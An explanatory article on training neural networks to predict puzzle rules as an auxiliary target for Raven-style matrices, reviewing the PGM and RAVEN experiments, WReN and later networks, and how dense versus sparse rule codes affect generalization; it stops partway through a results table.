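# Training neural networks to explain their answers in symbols as a way to improve relational reasoning

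## Relational puzzles and a network with two outputs

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training tunes until the program's outputs match a set of worked examples. Each example usually pairs an input with only the right answer. Researchers can also attach a reason, such as the rule behind a puzzle or the steps of a derivation, and train the network to output it along with the answer. Producing the reason is then an auxiliary task, an extra training target meant to improve what the network learns. Nobody needs the reason once the network is in use.

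The tasks require relational reasoning, which means reaching an answer from how things relate to each other and not from the properties of one thing alone. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, illustrate the difference with two questions about a picture of colored solids. A person can tell the size of the brown sphere by looking at it alone, but has to compare objects across the scene to tell whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. One strong network of the time correctly answered 85.3% of the questions about a single attribute, but only 52.3% of the questions that compared attributes. A baseline that was given the type of question but not the picture scored 51.3% on those comparisons. Careful tuning raised the network's score to 75.4%, still well below the 96% that people reach.

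Santoro and colleagues changed the architecture by adding a module that applies one small function to every pair of objects and sums the results, and it scored 97.1% on the comparisons. An explanation target instead changes what the network has to predict and leaves the architecture almost as it was.

### One matrix, two rules

The standard test bed is a puzzle that the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936 to measure human intelligence. A Raven's matrix is a grid of three by three panels with the last panel missing, and the test-taker picks the missing panel from a handful of candidates, typically eight. The drawings are simple, so nearly all the difficulty lies in finding out how the panels relate. Here is one such matrix in words, with lines drawn in shades of gray behind the shapes:

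| | Left panel | Middle panel | Right panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | squares; black and light gray lines | triangles; black and dark gray lines | squares and triangles; black lines |
| Middle row | circles and stars; light gray and dark gray lines | stars; light gray and black lines | circles and stars; light gray lines |
| Bottom row | circles; dark gray and black lines | circles and hexagons; dark gray and light gray lines | ? |

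A solver must first notice that the type of the shapes matters and that their size, number and position do not, even if those vary from panel to panel. The solver must then see that the shapes follow the rule OR, under which the right panel of each row holds every shape type found in either of the other two. The top row is also consistent with XOR, which keeps only the types that appear in exactly one of the two panels, because one panel has squares and the other has triangles. The middle row rules out XOR, which would have removed the stars because both panels contain them. The lines follow a different rule, AND, under which the right panel keeps only the shades that both other panels share. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) defines the three operations this way, on sets of attribute values. The missing panel therefore has circles and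 hexagons on dark gray lines.

That panel is correct only because it fits this grid, and in another grid it would be wrong. The meaning of "correct" is also somewhat loose. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* that a determined solver can invent a reason for any of the candidates, and that the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification.

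Barrett and colleagues generated the puzzles by computer, which removes ambiguity about the correct answer. Their generator draws between one and four rules, picks attribute values that obey them, fills in the remaining attributes without creating further patterns, and renders the result as pixels. Each rule is a triple of relation, object and attribute. The matrix above has the triples [OR, shape, type] and [AND, line, color]. A candidate is correct if it fits the rules that the generator drew. The generator can also record those rules as an explanation of each puzzle, so even a training set of a million puzzles needs no handwritten explanations.

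### Two heads and one loss

A network for these puzzles takes in the pixels of the eight given panels and the eight candidates. Its shared layers turn the pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), which two small output modules, called heads, take as input. The answer head gives each candidate a score, and the explanation head predicts the rules. The survey *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) describes a design in which the shared layers compute one vector per candidate and the explanation head uses the sum of all eight, so its prediction does not depend on which candidate the answer head ranks highest.

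Training needs a number for how wrong each head is. The softmax function turns the eight scores s_1 to s_8 into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_8))

The cross-entropy loss of the answer head is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct candidate c:

L_answer = −log p_c

A network that spreads its probability evenly over the eight candidates has a loss of log 8, about 2.08. If it puts 0.9 on the correct candidate, the loss drops to about 0.11.

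Several rules can hold in one puzzle, so the explanation head cannot use a single softmax over rules. Barrett and colleagues instead wrote each puzzle's rules as a vector of zeros and ones, the meta-target, whose layout later turned out to matter a good deal. For each position i the head outputs a separate probability q_i between 0 and 1, and the loss compares it with the target t_i:

L_explanation = −Σ_i [t_i log q_i + (1 − t_i) log(1 − q_i)]

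Only the first term counts when t_i is 1, and only the second when t_i is 0, so their sum is small when q_i is close to t_i. If the explanation were a program or a sentence, the head would output one symbol at a time, and each step would have a softmax loss like the answer head's.

Training minimizes the sum

L = L_answer + β·L_explanation

where the weight β sets how much the explanation counts. At β = 0 the network trains on answers alone. Barrett and colleagues used this sum in 2018, and rule prediction remains in use as auxiliary training on newer matrix benchmarks such as *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (2024).

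Suppose the network puts 0.9 on the correct candidate, but the explanation head gives only 0.2 to a position that ought to be 1, such as the one for OR. The answer contributes 0.11 to the loss, and that one position contributes 1.61. Training on answers alone would barely change the parameters, because the network already picks the right panel. With the explanation term included at β = 1, the loss is still large, and its gradient passes back through the explanation head into the shared layers, which the answer head also uses. The explanation can affect the answer only through these shared layers.

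No signal runs from the explanation head to the answer head, so an engineer can delete the explanation head after training without changing any answer. The finished network then takes no more computation to run than one trained on answers alone, and it needs no explanations for new puzzles. But this also means that the explanation output is not, in any direct sense, the reason for the answer.

### Input, side output or required step

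An explanation can be a side output, an input that the network receives along with the problem, or an intermediate step that the network must use to compute its answer. A medical example from *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997), a paper on training one network for several tasks at once, illustrates this choice. The task was to rank pneumonia patients by their risk of dying, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. For most of the roughly 14,000 past patients, the database held 30 measurements from before admission, such as age and pulse, and 35 laboratory results from after admission.

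The laboratory results would have been excellent inputs, but doctors do not have them yet when deciding whether to admit a patient, so Caruana used them as extra outputs. Error rates fell by about 6% to 12% across five cutoffs for "low risk", although only three of the differences were statistically significant. He also tried predicting the laboratory results first and using the predictions as inputs to the risk estimate, but that did not help as much.

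Caruana and de Sa, in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, suggest that laboratory values can help more as training targets than as inputs because a predicted value is noisy, and a network that takes it as an input passes the noise on to its answer, whereas the training target is the exact value from the records. They also built an artificial case in which an extra fact is useful as an output but not as an input. The network has to compute a function of A + B from binary codes for A and B, and the extra fact is the same function of A − B. For random numbers the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so knowing one barely helps to predict the other. But both require decoding A and B, and a network that must output both gets more training in decoding. Average error was 0.0648 without the extra fact, 0.0647 with it as an input and 0.0631 with it as an output. The gain is real but tiny,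 and Caruana and de Sa designed the problem to produce it. They also found that an extra feature helped more as an input when it was informative and nearly free of noise.

For the matrix, using the explanation as input would mean giving the network [OR, shape, type] and [AND, line, color] along with the panels. That makes the puzzle much easier, but somebody has to work out the rules of every new puzzle first. The strict form of the required step is a bottleneck, where the network computes the answer only from the explanation. The explanation would then have to list what the panels contain as well as the rules, since the rules alone do not single out a candidate. Caruana's rival method was looser, because the risk estimate could still draw on the original measurements. A wrong explanation generally leads to a wrong answer in a strict bottleneck, whereas a side output can be wrong without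 affecting the answer.

### Symbolic, correct and faithful

An explanation is symbolic if it consists of discrete symbols with fixed meanings, unlike, say, a heat map of the pixels that influenced an output. Rule labels are the simplest case. A program could take the union of the shape types in the left and middle panels, take the intersection of the line shades, and return the candidate that matches both. A proof would derive the missing panel in steps, each following from the grid or from earlier steps. A rationale would explain the answer in ordinary language, such as "the last panel has all the shapes from the other two, on the shade they share." These forms differ a lot in how much they specify. For example, the program spells out how to apply the rules, which the rule labels leave out.

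An explanation in any form can be correct without being faithful. It is correct if it accurately states why the answer is right, and for a generated puzzle, a program can check this against the generator's record. A faithful explanation describes how the network computed the answer, which the generator does not record.

Correctness and faithfulness can easily differ in a network with two heads. Barrett and colleagues trained one network on only the eight candidates, without the grid, and it chose correctly 22.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for blind guessing, so the candidates contain some usable regularities. A network's explanation head could output both rules perfectly while its answer head relied on those regularities, and the explanation would then be correct but unfaithful. A network could also mistake OR for XOR, give XOR as its explanation, and accordingly choose the panel with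 only hexagons. That explanation would be faithful but incorrect. L_explanation scores explanations against the true rules, so it measures only correctness.

### New puzzles and held-out rules

The usual argument for the extra target is that it improves generalization, meaning performance on examples outside the training set. Abu-Mostafa (1995) illustrates the opposite, memorization, with tour guides at the Pyramids who deliver a long talk in English and answer common questions perfectly, but can't answer other questions because they don't speak English.

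An ordinary test would not always expose such a guide. If the test puzzles come from the same generator with the same settings, the pixels are new but the kinds of puzzle are familiar. A held-out test is stricter because the researchers keep certain rules, combinations or values out of the training set and then test on those. For the matrix above, training could include [OR, shape, type] and [AND, line, color], but never in the same puzzle. It could leave out [AND, line, color] altogether, while still showing AND on other attributes and line color under other relations. Or it could show only dark lines, with light ones kept for the test. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Santoro, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), a blog post with the same title as the paper, gives the example of a network that is trained on progressions only in the color of lines and must then recognize one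 in the size of shapes. A person who understood "increasing" would have little trouble with this change.

In the 2018 experiments, the explanation target helped most with new combinations of familiar rules and helped little or not at all when the rules were new. Its benefit for generalization therefore depends on which of these tests is used.

### From hints to multitask learning

The idea is older than the puzzle datasets. In 1990 Yaser Abu-Mostafa, an engineer at Caltech, published a paper on learning from hints in neural networks. It dealt with invariances, such as the fact that a tree remains a tree when it shifts within the picture. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) extended this to any property the designer knows the target function has. Each hint gets its own error measure. For example, if the designer knows that f(−x) = −f(x), the error on this hint for the network's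 function g at a point x is (g(x) + g(−x))². Training minimizes a weighted sum of these errors, with the ordinary worked examples treated as one more hint. The sum with β has the same form, with two terms.

Most of these hints constrain the main output, whereas an explanation has its own output. The explanation head is closer to what Abu-Mostafa called a catalytic hint, where the network must directly learn a feature that is useful for the main task. Suddarth and Kergosien (1990) and Suddarth and Holden (1991) also gave networks extra outputs to inject rules about what to learn.

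Abu-Mostafa also tested whether the content of a hint matters. Using exchange rates between the dollar and four other currencies, his group trained a network with the hint that a price pattern should mean the same for either currency in a pair. Trading profits rose in all four markets. A random hint had no effect, and a false hint quickly made performance worse.

Caruana turned the extra outputs into a general method. In one experiment, a network learned to steer from simulated strips of road while eight more outputs reported features such as the positions of the road's edges and center line. Its steering error was 16% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone. When Caruana shuffled the extra targets in his experiments, so that each example had another example's values, the benefit disappeared. He also found that extra tasks sometimes did harm, an effect now known as negative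 transfer, and he advised testing the method on each new problem.

Caruana's extra targets were mostly facts about each case, such as where the edge of the road is or what a blood test will show. Barrett and colleagues chose targets that explain why an answer is right. They hypothesized that a network trained to predict the relations, objects and attributes behind a puzzle might develop internal representations that generalize better.

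## The 2018 experiment with Raven-style puzzles

Barrett and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, tested whether neural networks can solve Raven-style puzzles and whether the skill carries over to test puzzles that differ from the training puzzles in a controlled way. Often it did not, so they tried the explanation target as a remedy.

Raven designed his matrices by hand, and there are far too few to train a network, so the researchers generated a dataset called Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). It comes in eight versions, each with 1.2 million puzzles for training, 20,000 for validation (checking progress during training) and 200,000 for testing.

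### Building a puzzle from triples

PGM has five relations. OR, XOR and AND work on sets of values, as in the matrix with the circles and hexagons. Under progression, the value of an attribute such as size increases from panel to panel. Under consistent union, three panels take their values from one common set, for example a square, a circle and a triangle in any order. Each relation applies to one attribute (size, type, color, position or number) of one kind of object (shapes or background lines).

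Multiplying these out gives 50 triples, but only 29 are usable. Lines, for instance, have only a color and a type, and a progression on line type would make no sense because line types have no natural order. The generator also never combines number and position rules in one matrix, since the number of shapes limits which positions they can fill.

Each attribute has a short list of values, such as ten shades of gray, ten sizes or seven types of shape. The triple [progression, shape, size] can therefore produce many pictures that pose the same abstract problem. A puzzle can have up to four triples, but most have one. The average is 1.37, according to *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*.

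Attributes without a rule can stay constant or vary at random. Those that vary at random are distractors, which Raven's harder puzzles also have. The best network in the 2018 experiment solved 78.3% of test puzzles without distractors and 62.6% with them. All the results below are for puzzles with distractors.

### Eight ways to divide training from test

The eight versions, or splits, differ in what the researchers kept out of training.

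| Split | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | any triples and values | new puzzles of the same kinds |
| Interpolation | every second value of color and size | the values in between |
| Extrapolation | lower half of the color and size values | upper half |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 16 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | the other 4 pairs |
| Held-out triple pairs | 360 of the 400 possible pairs of triples | the other 40 pairs |
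| Held-out triples | 22 of the 29 triples | at least one of the other 7 |
| Held-out line type | no rules on the type of lines | at least one such rule |
| Held-out shape color | no rules on the color of shapes | at least one such rule |

Holding out a pair of attributes is stricter than holding out a pair of triples. If the pair is shape type and line color, for example, no training puzzle combines a rule about shape type with a rule about line color, whatever the relations are.

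The validation puzzles always follow the training column of the table, so the difference between validation and test accuracy shows how much accuracy the network loses on puzzles that differ from those it trained on. The test sets vary in difficulty, so Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores across splits. Comparing scores on the same split with and without the explanation target is safer.

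### The Wild Relation Network

The Wild Relation Network (WReN) did best. It is named after Mary Wild, who developed the matrices with her husband, John Raven. The network takes the pairwise module that Santoro and colleagues had used on pictures of colored solids and applies it to whole panels.

Each panel is an image of 80 by 80 pixels. A small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across the image, turns it into a vector and treats every panel separately. The network then adds a label for the panel's place in the grid. To judge candidate k, it takes the vectors x_1 to x_8 of the given panels together with the vector c_k of the candidate, and computes

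s_k = f( Σ g(y, z) )

where y and z run over all nine vectors. The function g, a network of four layers, compares two panels at a time. With nine vectors there are 81 ordered pairs, counting each panel with itself. The network adds up the 81 results, and a second small network, f, turns the sum into a single score. It repeats this for all eight candidates with the same parameters, and the eight scores go through the softmax function.

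A sum has no order, so without the position labels the network could not tell a row from any other three panels. Comparing panels in pairs also fits the task imperfectly, because OR and XOR relate three panels. No single pair contains the whole rule, so f has to infer it from the sum.

WReN still beat every other model the researchers tried. On the neutral split it reached 62.6%, against 33.0% for a plain convolutional network, 35.8% for an LSTM (a network that reads the panels one after another) and 42.0% for ResNet-50, a much deeper network for image recognition. A ResNet that scored each candidate separately, as WReN does, reached 48.0%. Scoring candidates separately therefore helps somewhat, but it can't account for most of WReN's lead.

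WReN's accuracy varied widely with the type of puzzle. On puzzles with a single rule, it solved 80.1% of those about the number of shapes but only 26.4% of those about their size. It did better on OR (64.7%) than on XOR (53.2%). Accuracy fell from 68.5% with one rule to 51.1% with two and 44.5% with three, then rose slightly to 48.4% with four, perhaps because a fourth rule also gives more evidence about the answer. The poor result on size suggests that the network often failed to detect small differences, a problem of perception more than of logic.

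Barrett and colleagues did not measure a human baseline, because people don't practise on a million puzzles before taking such a test. They found informally that very experienced people could score above 80%, while newcomers often failed every question.

### Twelve extra outputs

For the explanation task, the meta-target has 12 positions: two for the objects, five for the attributes and five for the relations. In the order shape, line, color, number, position, size, type, progression, XOR, OR, AND, consistent union, the two rules of the example matrix become

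[OR, shape, type] = 100000100100

[AND, line, color] = 011000000010

and the meta-target has a 1 wherever either code has one:

111000100110

This is a dense code, and it does not record that OR goes with shape type and AND with line color.

Producing the explanation adds little to the network. The last layer of f has 13 outputs, which fits one answer score plus the 12 positions. If so, the answer and the explanation share the panel encoder, the pairwise comparisons and all of f except its last layer.

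The researchers set the weight β to 10, which is large. A network that gives every position a probability of 0.5 has an explanation loss of 12 × log 2, or about 8.3, which the weight raises to 83. Guessing among the eight candidates has a loss of only 2.08. If the explanation loss is an average over the positions instead of a sum, it is still 6.9 after weighting. Either way, the explanation loss makes up most of the total loss at the start of training, so calling it "auxiliary" understates its role. The researchers reported results only for β = 0 and β = 10, so it is unclear whether a smaller weight would have done as well or better.

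### Gains for new combinations, almost none for new rules

The table gives WReN's accuracy in percent. Blind guessing would score 12.5%.

| Split | Validation, β = 0 | Test, β = 0 | Validation, β = 10 | Test, β = 10 | Change in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 76.9 | +14.3 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 | 73.4 | 51.7 | +24.5 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9 | 41.9 | 74.5 | 56.3 | +14.4 |
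| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 92.3 | 67.4 | +3.0 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 80.0 | 20.1 | +1.1 |
| Held-out line type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 78.1 | 16.4 | +2.0 |
| Held-out shape color | 59.1 | 12.5 | 85.2 | 13.0 | +0.5 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 93.6 | 15.5 | −1.7 |

The explanation target raised validation accuracy, measured on familiar kinds of puzzle, by 10.6 to 26.7 points in every split. Test accuracy rose comparably only in the neutral split and in the two splits where familiar rules or attributes appear in new pairs. When the test required a new rule, or a rule on a new attribute, the network's accuracy stayed close to chance. The contrast is most striking in the extrapolation split, where WReN with the explanation target solved 93.6% of puzzles with colors and sizes from the lower half of the range, but 15.5% of those from the upper half.

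As a result, the gap between validation and test accuracy widened in six of the eight splits. Most of the improvement from the explanation target was on puzzles similar to those in the training set, but test accuracy fell only in the extrapolation split. The paper gives a single figure for each result and no spread across repeated training runs, so changes of a point or two could be due to chance.

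The explanation target can't help with unfamiliar values because its loss applies only to training puzzles, which contain no information about what the upper half of the range looks like. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the network fails to perceive such inputs properly. In the split without shape-color rules, the training set is even misleading. The color of shapes is always constant or random there, so ignoring it helps the network during training, and correct rule labels don't change that.

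The result for held-out triples was more disappointing, with WReN's accuracy rising only from 19.0% to 20.1%. This was despite the fact that each part of a held-out rule appeared in other rules during training, and the network was trained on all three of the relevant positions in the meta-target. Learning to name the parts of a rule was evidently not enough for the network to apply them in a new rule.

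### Does pressure toward symbols explain the gain?

Barrett and colleagues cautiously suggest that a network becomes better at combining what it knows when it must represent a puzzle's principles in a form that converts easily into symbols. The results on the two splits with held-out pairs fit this explanation well.

But a network that got better at puzzles in general would also do better on these splits. On attribute pairs, test accuracy rose by 24.5 points and validation accuracy by 26.7, so the gap between them widened slightly. The evidence for better recombination is stronger in proportional terms. The share of above-chance validation accuracy that carried over to new attribute pairs rose from 43% at β = 0 to 64% at β = 10. For triple pairs, the share rose from 57% to 71%, and the gap in points also shrank. For interpolation, the share fell from 78% to 69%. There is therefore some evidence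 that recombination specifically improved, but less than the gains in test accuracy suggest.

The experiment also can't show whether WReN improved because of the content of the explanations or just because it had a second target. An obvious control would scramble the explanations across puzzles, as Caruana had done with his extra targets. If scrambled explanations had helped WReN, the gain would have come from a side effect of the added loss, such as noise that prevents memorization.

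Another useful control would be a target of the same size made up of 12 facts about the picture that are irrelevant to the rules, such as whether the top left panel contains a star. WReN was bad at distinguishing small differences in size, so any target that forced the encoder to capture more detail might have helped. If the irrelevant facts helped as much as the rules, it would be wrong to attribute the improvement to explanation.

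Neither of these would test the claim about symbols. To test it, one could mix the 12 positions into 12 other numbers with a fixed formula that preserves all the information, then train the network to predict those numbers. The benefit should shrink if it depends on discrete symbols and mostly remain if it depends on the information.

The paper does include a partial control, a network that sees only the eight candidates. Adding the explanation target lowered its accuracy on the neutral split from 22.4% to 13.5%, barely above chance. The candidates alone reveal little about the rules, so the network could hardly learn this heavily weighted task, which probably overwhelmed the weak training signal from the answers. An extra target of this size therefore doesn't automatically help, and it can do harm when the input lacks the information needed to predict it. The control is only partial because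 the network was a ResNet, not a WReN, and because it doesn't test a target that is predictable but irrelevant.

Barrett and colleagues also found that WReN chose the right panel far more often when it predicted the rules correctly, but this could be because some puzzles were easier, which would make both its panel choices and its rule predictions more accurate.

### Specialist networks by 2026

Results from later networks considerably strengthen the case for recombination. WReN's gains are hard to interpret because it had plenty of room to improve on familiar puzzles. The network in *DIO* (2025) has almost no such room, since it solves 98.1% of the neutral test puzzles when trained on answers alone.

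It also uses reference vectors as its explanation target instead of the 12-position code, with one vector for each entry in the generator's record of rules. The network computes internal vectors that represent the patterns in the matrix and uses them to score the candidates. An added loss pulls these internal vectors toward the reference vectors. The rule labels therefore directly affect the vectors that determine the answer, whereas WReN's explanation was a side output. Test accuracy in percent was as follows:

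| Split | *DIO*, answers only | *DIO*, with rule labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 98.1 | 99.6 | +1.5 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 29.9 | 98.3 | +68.4 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 45.5 | 98.3 | +52.8 |
| Interpolation | 82.0 | 93.2 | +11.2 |
| Held-out triples | 23.3 | 28.8 | +5.5 |
| Held-out line type | 26.5 | 27.2 | +0.7 |
| Held-out shape color | 13.6 | 14.4 | +0.8 |
| Extrapolation | 18.8 | 13.8 | −5.0 |

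A network can evidently solve nearly every familiar puzzle and still fail most of the time when two familiar attributes appear together for the first time. Rule labels nearly eliminate that failure. Getting better at familiar puzzles in general cannot explain this, since only 1.9 points were left to gain on them. But the comparison is between true rule labels and no labels, so it provides little evidence about whether the symbols themselves matter.

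As in 2018, rule labels help a little on held-out triples and almost not at all on held-out attributes, and they make extrapolation worse. *Johnny* (Song and Yuan, 2025) reports nearly the same pattern for a similar network. With rule labels, its accuracy on the two kinds of held-out pairs rises from 29.3% and 45.1% to 98.0% on both, while its accuracy on extrapolation falls from 18.7% to 13.0%. The two networks come from the same research group, so this is not an independent replication. But extrapolation has now fallen in all three networks tested, including WReN, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the small drop in 2018.

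Many researchers have moved from PGM to a smaller dataset called RAVEN, which has 42,000 training puzzles and more rules per puzzle. Early scores on RAVEN were misleading because the wrong candidates were variations on the right one, so a network could ignore the grid and pick the candidate with the most common attributes. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* recounts that networks shown only the candidates scored almost perfectly. Such networks score at chance on a corrected version, I-RAVEN. *DIO* reports 99.2% on I-RAVEN after training on answers alone and 99.9% with rule labels.

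Networks also struggle with new rules on I-RAVEN, even when they don't have to interpret pictures. Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, replaced the pictures with lists of numbers for the type, size, color and angle of each shape, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on answers only. The transformer chose correctly 92.6% of the time on rules it had seen in training. When Li removed all progressions from training, it scored 47.0% on them. When Li removed both progression and arithmetic rules, it scored 31.5% on the omitted rules. In the simplest layout, with one shape per panel, it still got 96.9% of the individual symbols right on progressions, but chose the right candidate only 45.3% of the time. Candidates often differ in only one or two symbols, so getting one symbol wrong often leads to the wrong choice.

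### General models

Chatbots and other general models face these puzzles without special training, so their scores measure something different. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It gave them 140 RAVEN puzzles as pictures and 200 matrices of character strings, where a rule might be that the strings get longer along a row.

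On the text matrices with eight options, GPT-5 scored 54.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.0% and Grok 4 Fast scored 69.0%, while nine human volunteers averaged 43.0%. The models did worse on pictures than on text, whereas people do better on pictures, averaging 81.4% on RAVEN's. In their written reasoning, some models described visual features that weren't there, or chose grander ideas like a "symmetry grid" over a simple rule such as XOR. All ten models date from 2025, so these figures may well understate what general models could do by the end of 2026.

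Models that generate video are similarly uneven. In *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025), OpenAI's Sora-2 did very well on progressions of shape and number but had trouble with rotations and multi-rule puzzles. Luma Ray-2 failed the matrices entirely.

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave their ten models hints about which patterns to look for, a weak form of explanation supplied as input. A few scores dropped, most barely changed, and the average effect was not significant for pictures or for text. The researchers conclude that these models can mostly identify which patterns to consider, and that their difficulty is with the abstract reasoning itself.

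## How the rules are encoded as a training target

The dense code for the example matrix, 111000100110, has a 1 for shape, line, color, type, OR and AND. Four different pairs of rules produce that same code:

| | Rule for shapes | Rule for lines |
|---|---|---|
| Example matrix | OR on type | AND on color |
| Relations swapped | AND on type | OR on color |
| Attributes swapped | OR on color | AND on type |
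| Both swapped | AND on color | OR on type |

All four are possible puzzles, since the PGM generator allows both relations on the color and type of both objects. Puzzles with three or four rules can also produce the code, which brings the total to at least 42 sets of rules.

These puzzles need different answers. The missing panel in the example has circles and hexagons on dark gray lines. If the relations were swapped, it would have only circles, the one shape found in both of the other panels in its row, on lines of every shade found in either panel. A network that confuses the two pairs of rules picks the wrong panel, yet its explanation loss can be near zero. Only the answer loss trains the shared layers to represent which relation applies to which object.

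*Multi-Label Contrastive Learning for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2020) proposed a sparse code with one position for every complete rule. For PGM that makes 50 positions, 21 of which are always 0 because the generator never uses those triples. The code for the example matrix has 1s at [OR, shape, type] and [AND, line, color] and 0s in the other 48 positions. Each of the swapped puzzles has its 1s in different positions, so a program can read the rules back exactly.

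For a puzzle with a single rule, the two codes contain the same information, because the dense code then has exactly one relation, one object and one attribute. Most PGM puzzles have a single rule. Every RAVEN puzzle has more than one, so the dense code loses much more information on RAVEN than on PGM.

### Rule prediction fails on RAVEN

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) introduced the RAVEN dataset to get more varied puzzles than PGM's. It has seven layouts, from a single centered shape to panels whose two parts, such as a left and a right half, follow separate rules. Each rule pairs a relation with an attribute. The relations are constant, progression, arithmetic (the third panel is the sum or difference of the first two) and distribute three (each row contains the same three values). The attributes are number, position, type, size and color. Every attribute has to follow a rule, even if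 it only stays constant, and a puzzle has 6.29 rules on average.

Zhang and colleagues trained two networks to predict rules, trying to repeat the 2018 success. WReN scored 14.69% with or without rule prediction. Their best network combined a ResNet with a Dynamic Residual Tree (DRT), a module that processes image features along a tree describing the puzzle's layout. Rule prediction cut its accuracy from 59.56% to 20.71%.

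The WReN result means little because the network started barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. But a loss of 39 points is far too large to ignore, even though the paper gives only one figure for each network.

Using the layout itself as the second target lowered accuracy from 59.56% to 56.86% for the ResNet with DRT, and from 14.69% to 12.58% for WReN. The drop is less surprising for the ResNet, since its tree module already receives the layout as an input and has little to learn from predicting it. The same ResNet without the tree scored 53.43%, about six points lower than with it. The layout therefore helped as an input but hurt as an extra output, the reverse of what Caruana found with his laboratory results.

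The code probably explains part of the failure of rule prediction. RAVEN's dense code has nine positions, four for the relations and five for the attributes. Type, size and color always follow some rule, so their positions are 1 in every puzzle and carry no information. The code also merges the two parts of a panel. A two-part puzzle can have eight rules drawn from only four relations, so the relation positions are often all 1 as well, and the target barely changes from puzzle to puzzle.

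A nearly constant target would explain why rule prediction did not help. It explains less well why rule prediction hurt performance, because a network can learn to output a constant without changing its shared layers much. Conflicting gradients from the two losses might also have caused the harm.

### Answering without reading the grid

A flaw in RAVEN's candidate answers makes the result harder to interpret. A model can find the right answer without the grid by picking the most common value of each attribute among the candidates. For example, if the right answer is a large gray triangle, the wrong ones might include a large gray square, a small gray triangle and a large black triangle.

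Neural networks readily learn this shortcut. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* lists three networks that saw only the candidate answers and scored between 71.9% and 94.2%. All three beat the ResNet with DRT, which scored 59.56% even though it also saw the grid.

Networks that were given the grid also lost accuracy on the corrected dataset, I-RAVEN. CoPINet, which has a module that contrasts the candidates, fell from 91.4% to 46.1%. The ResNet with DRT fell from 59.6% to 40.4%, so its original score probably came partly from the shortcut.

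The flaw may explain part of the failure of rule prediction, but it can't explain all of it, because dense rule prediction can also do harm on I-RAVEN, where the shortcut doesn't exist. The shortcut requires comparing the candidates, whereas the rules are visible only in the grid. If the second loss made the shared layers focus on the grid, the network could have lost its shortcut without learning to solve the puzzles properly. This is conjecture, because the experiment had no version with corrected candidates and so can't separate the effect of the flaw from that of the code.

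### Dense and sparse codes on corrected puzzles

Małkiński and Mańdziuk compared the two codes on I-RAVEN, which they call Balanced-RAVEN. Their sparse code for it has 38 positions. It covers 19 of the 20 possible pairs of relation and attribute, leaving out arithmetic on type because it makes little sense. Each pair has two positions, one for each part of the panel. The code thus records which relation applies to which attribute, and in which part of the panel.

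The experiments used three networks, SCL (the Scattering Compositional Learner), HriNet and CoPINet. Each was trained four times, with β = 10 whenever there was an explanation. SCL splits its vectors into groups and applies the same small module to every group. HriNet has separate pathways for single panels, rows and pairs of rows. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

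| Network | Answers only | Dense code | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCL | 82.8 ± 0.7 | 86.9 ± 3.5 | 95.9 ± 0.3 |
| HriNet | 50.6 ± 1.3 | 51.6 ± 1.5 | 57.0 ± 1.6 |
| CoPINet | 44.8 ± 0.8 | 32.2 ± 1.9 | 46.8 ± 2.3 |

All three networks scored 5 to 15 points higher with the sparse code than with the dense code. Since both codes come from the same record of the rules, this is good evidence that the form of the explanation matters.

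Compared with training on answers alone, the results are more mixed. With the dense code, HriNet's gain is within the variation between runs, SCL's is uncertain, and CoPINet lost 12.6 points. With the sparse code, SCL made about three-quarters fewer errors and HriNet gained 6.4 points. CoPINet's gain of 2.0 points is smaller than the standard deviation, so the sparse code mainly helped it by avoiding the loss seen with the dense code.

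SCL's gain may also be smaller than it appears. The network's developers had reported 95.0% on these puzzles after training on answers alone, whereas Małkiński and Mańdziuk obtained 82.8%. The sparse code improves on the developers' figure by less than one point. It may therefore have helped mostly by compensating for a training procedure that suited SCL badly, which would still be useful, rather than by teaching the network something it could not learn from answers alone.

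A later experiment also shows that a good code isn't enough by itself to reach 95.9%. In *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk again trained SCL on I-RAVEN with the sparse code, but with a lower weight (β = 1) and a different learning rate. It scored 83.4%, about the same as their earlier SCL with no explanation at all. Either change could account for the drop from 95.9%.

### Knowing the rules without finding the answer

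Małkiński and Mańdziuk also tested how much of the answer a network learns from the rules alone. They first trained the shared layers without the usual answer loss, then froze them and trained only a linear answer head on top. This head should do well if the frozen vectors already separate right candidates from wrong ones.

The advance training normally combined a loss for rule prediction, using the sparse code, with a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss makes the vectors of two correctly completed puzzles more similar if they share at least one rule, and pushes them away from the vectors of other puzzles, including copies of the matrix with a wrong candidate filled in. The table gives answer accuracy in percent for different versions of this training.

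| Advance training | SCL | HriNet | CoPINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 95.7 | 56.2 | 57.1 |
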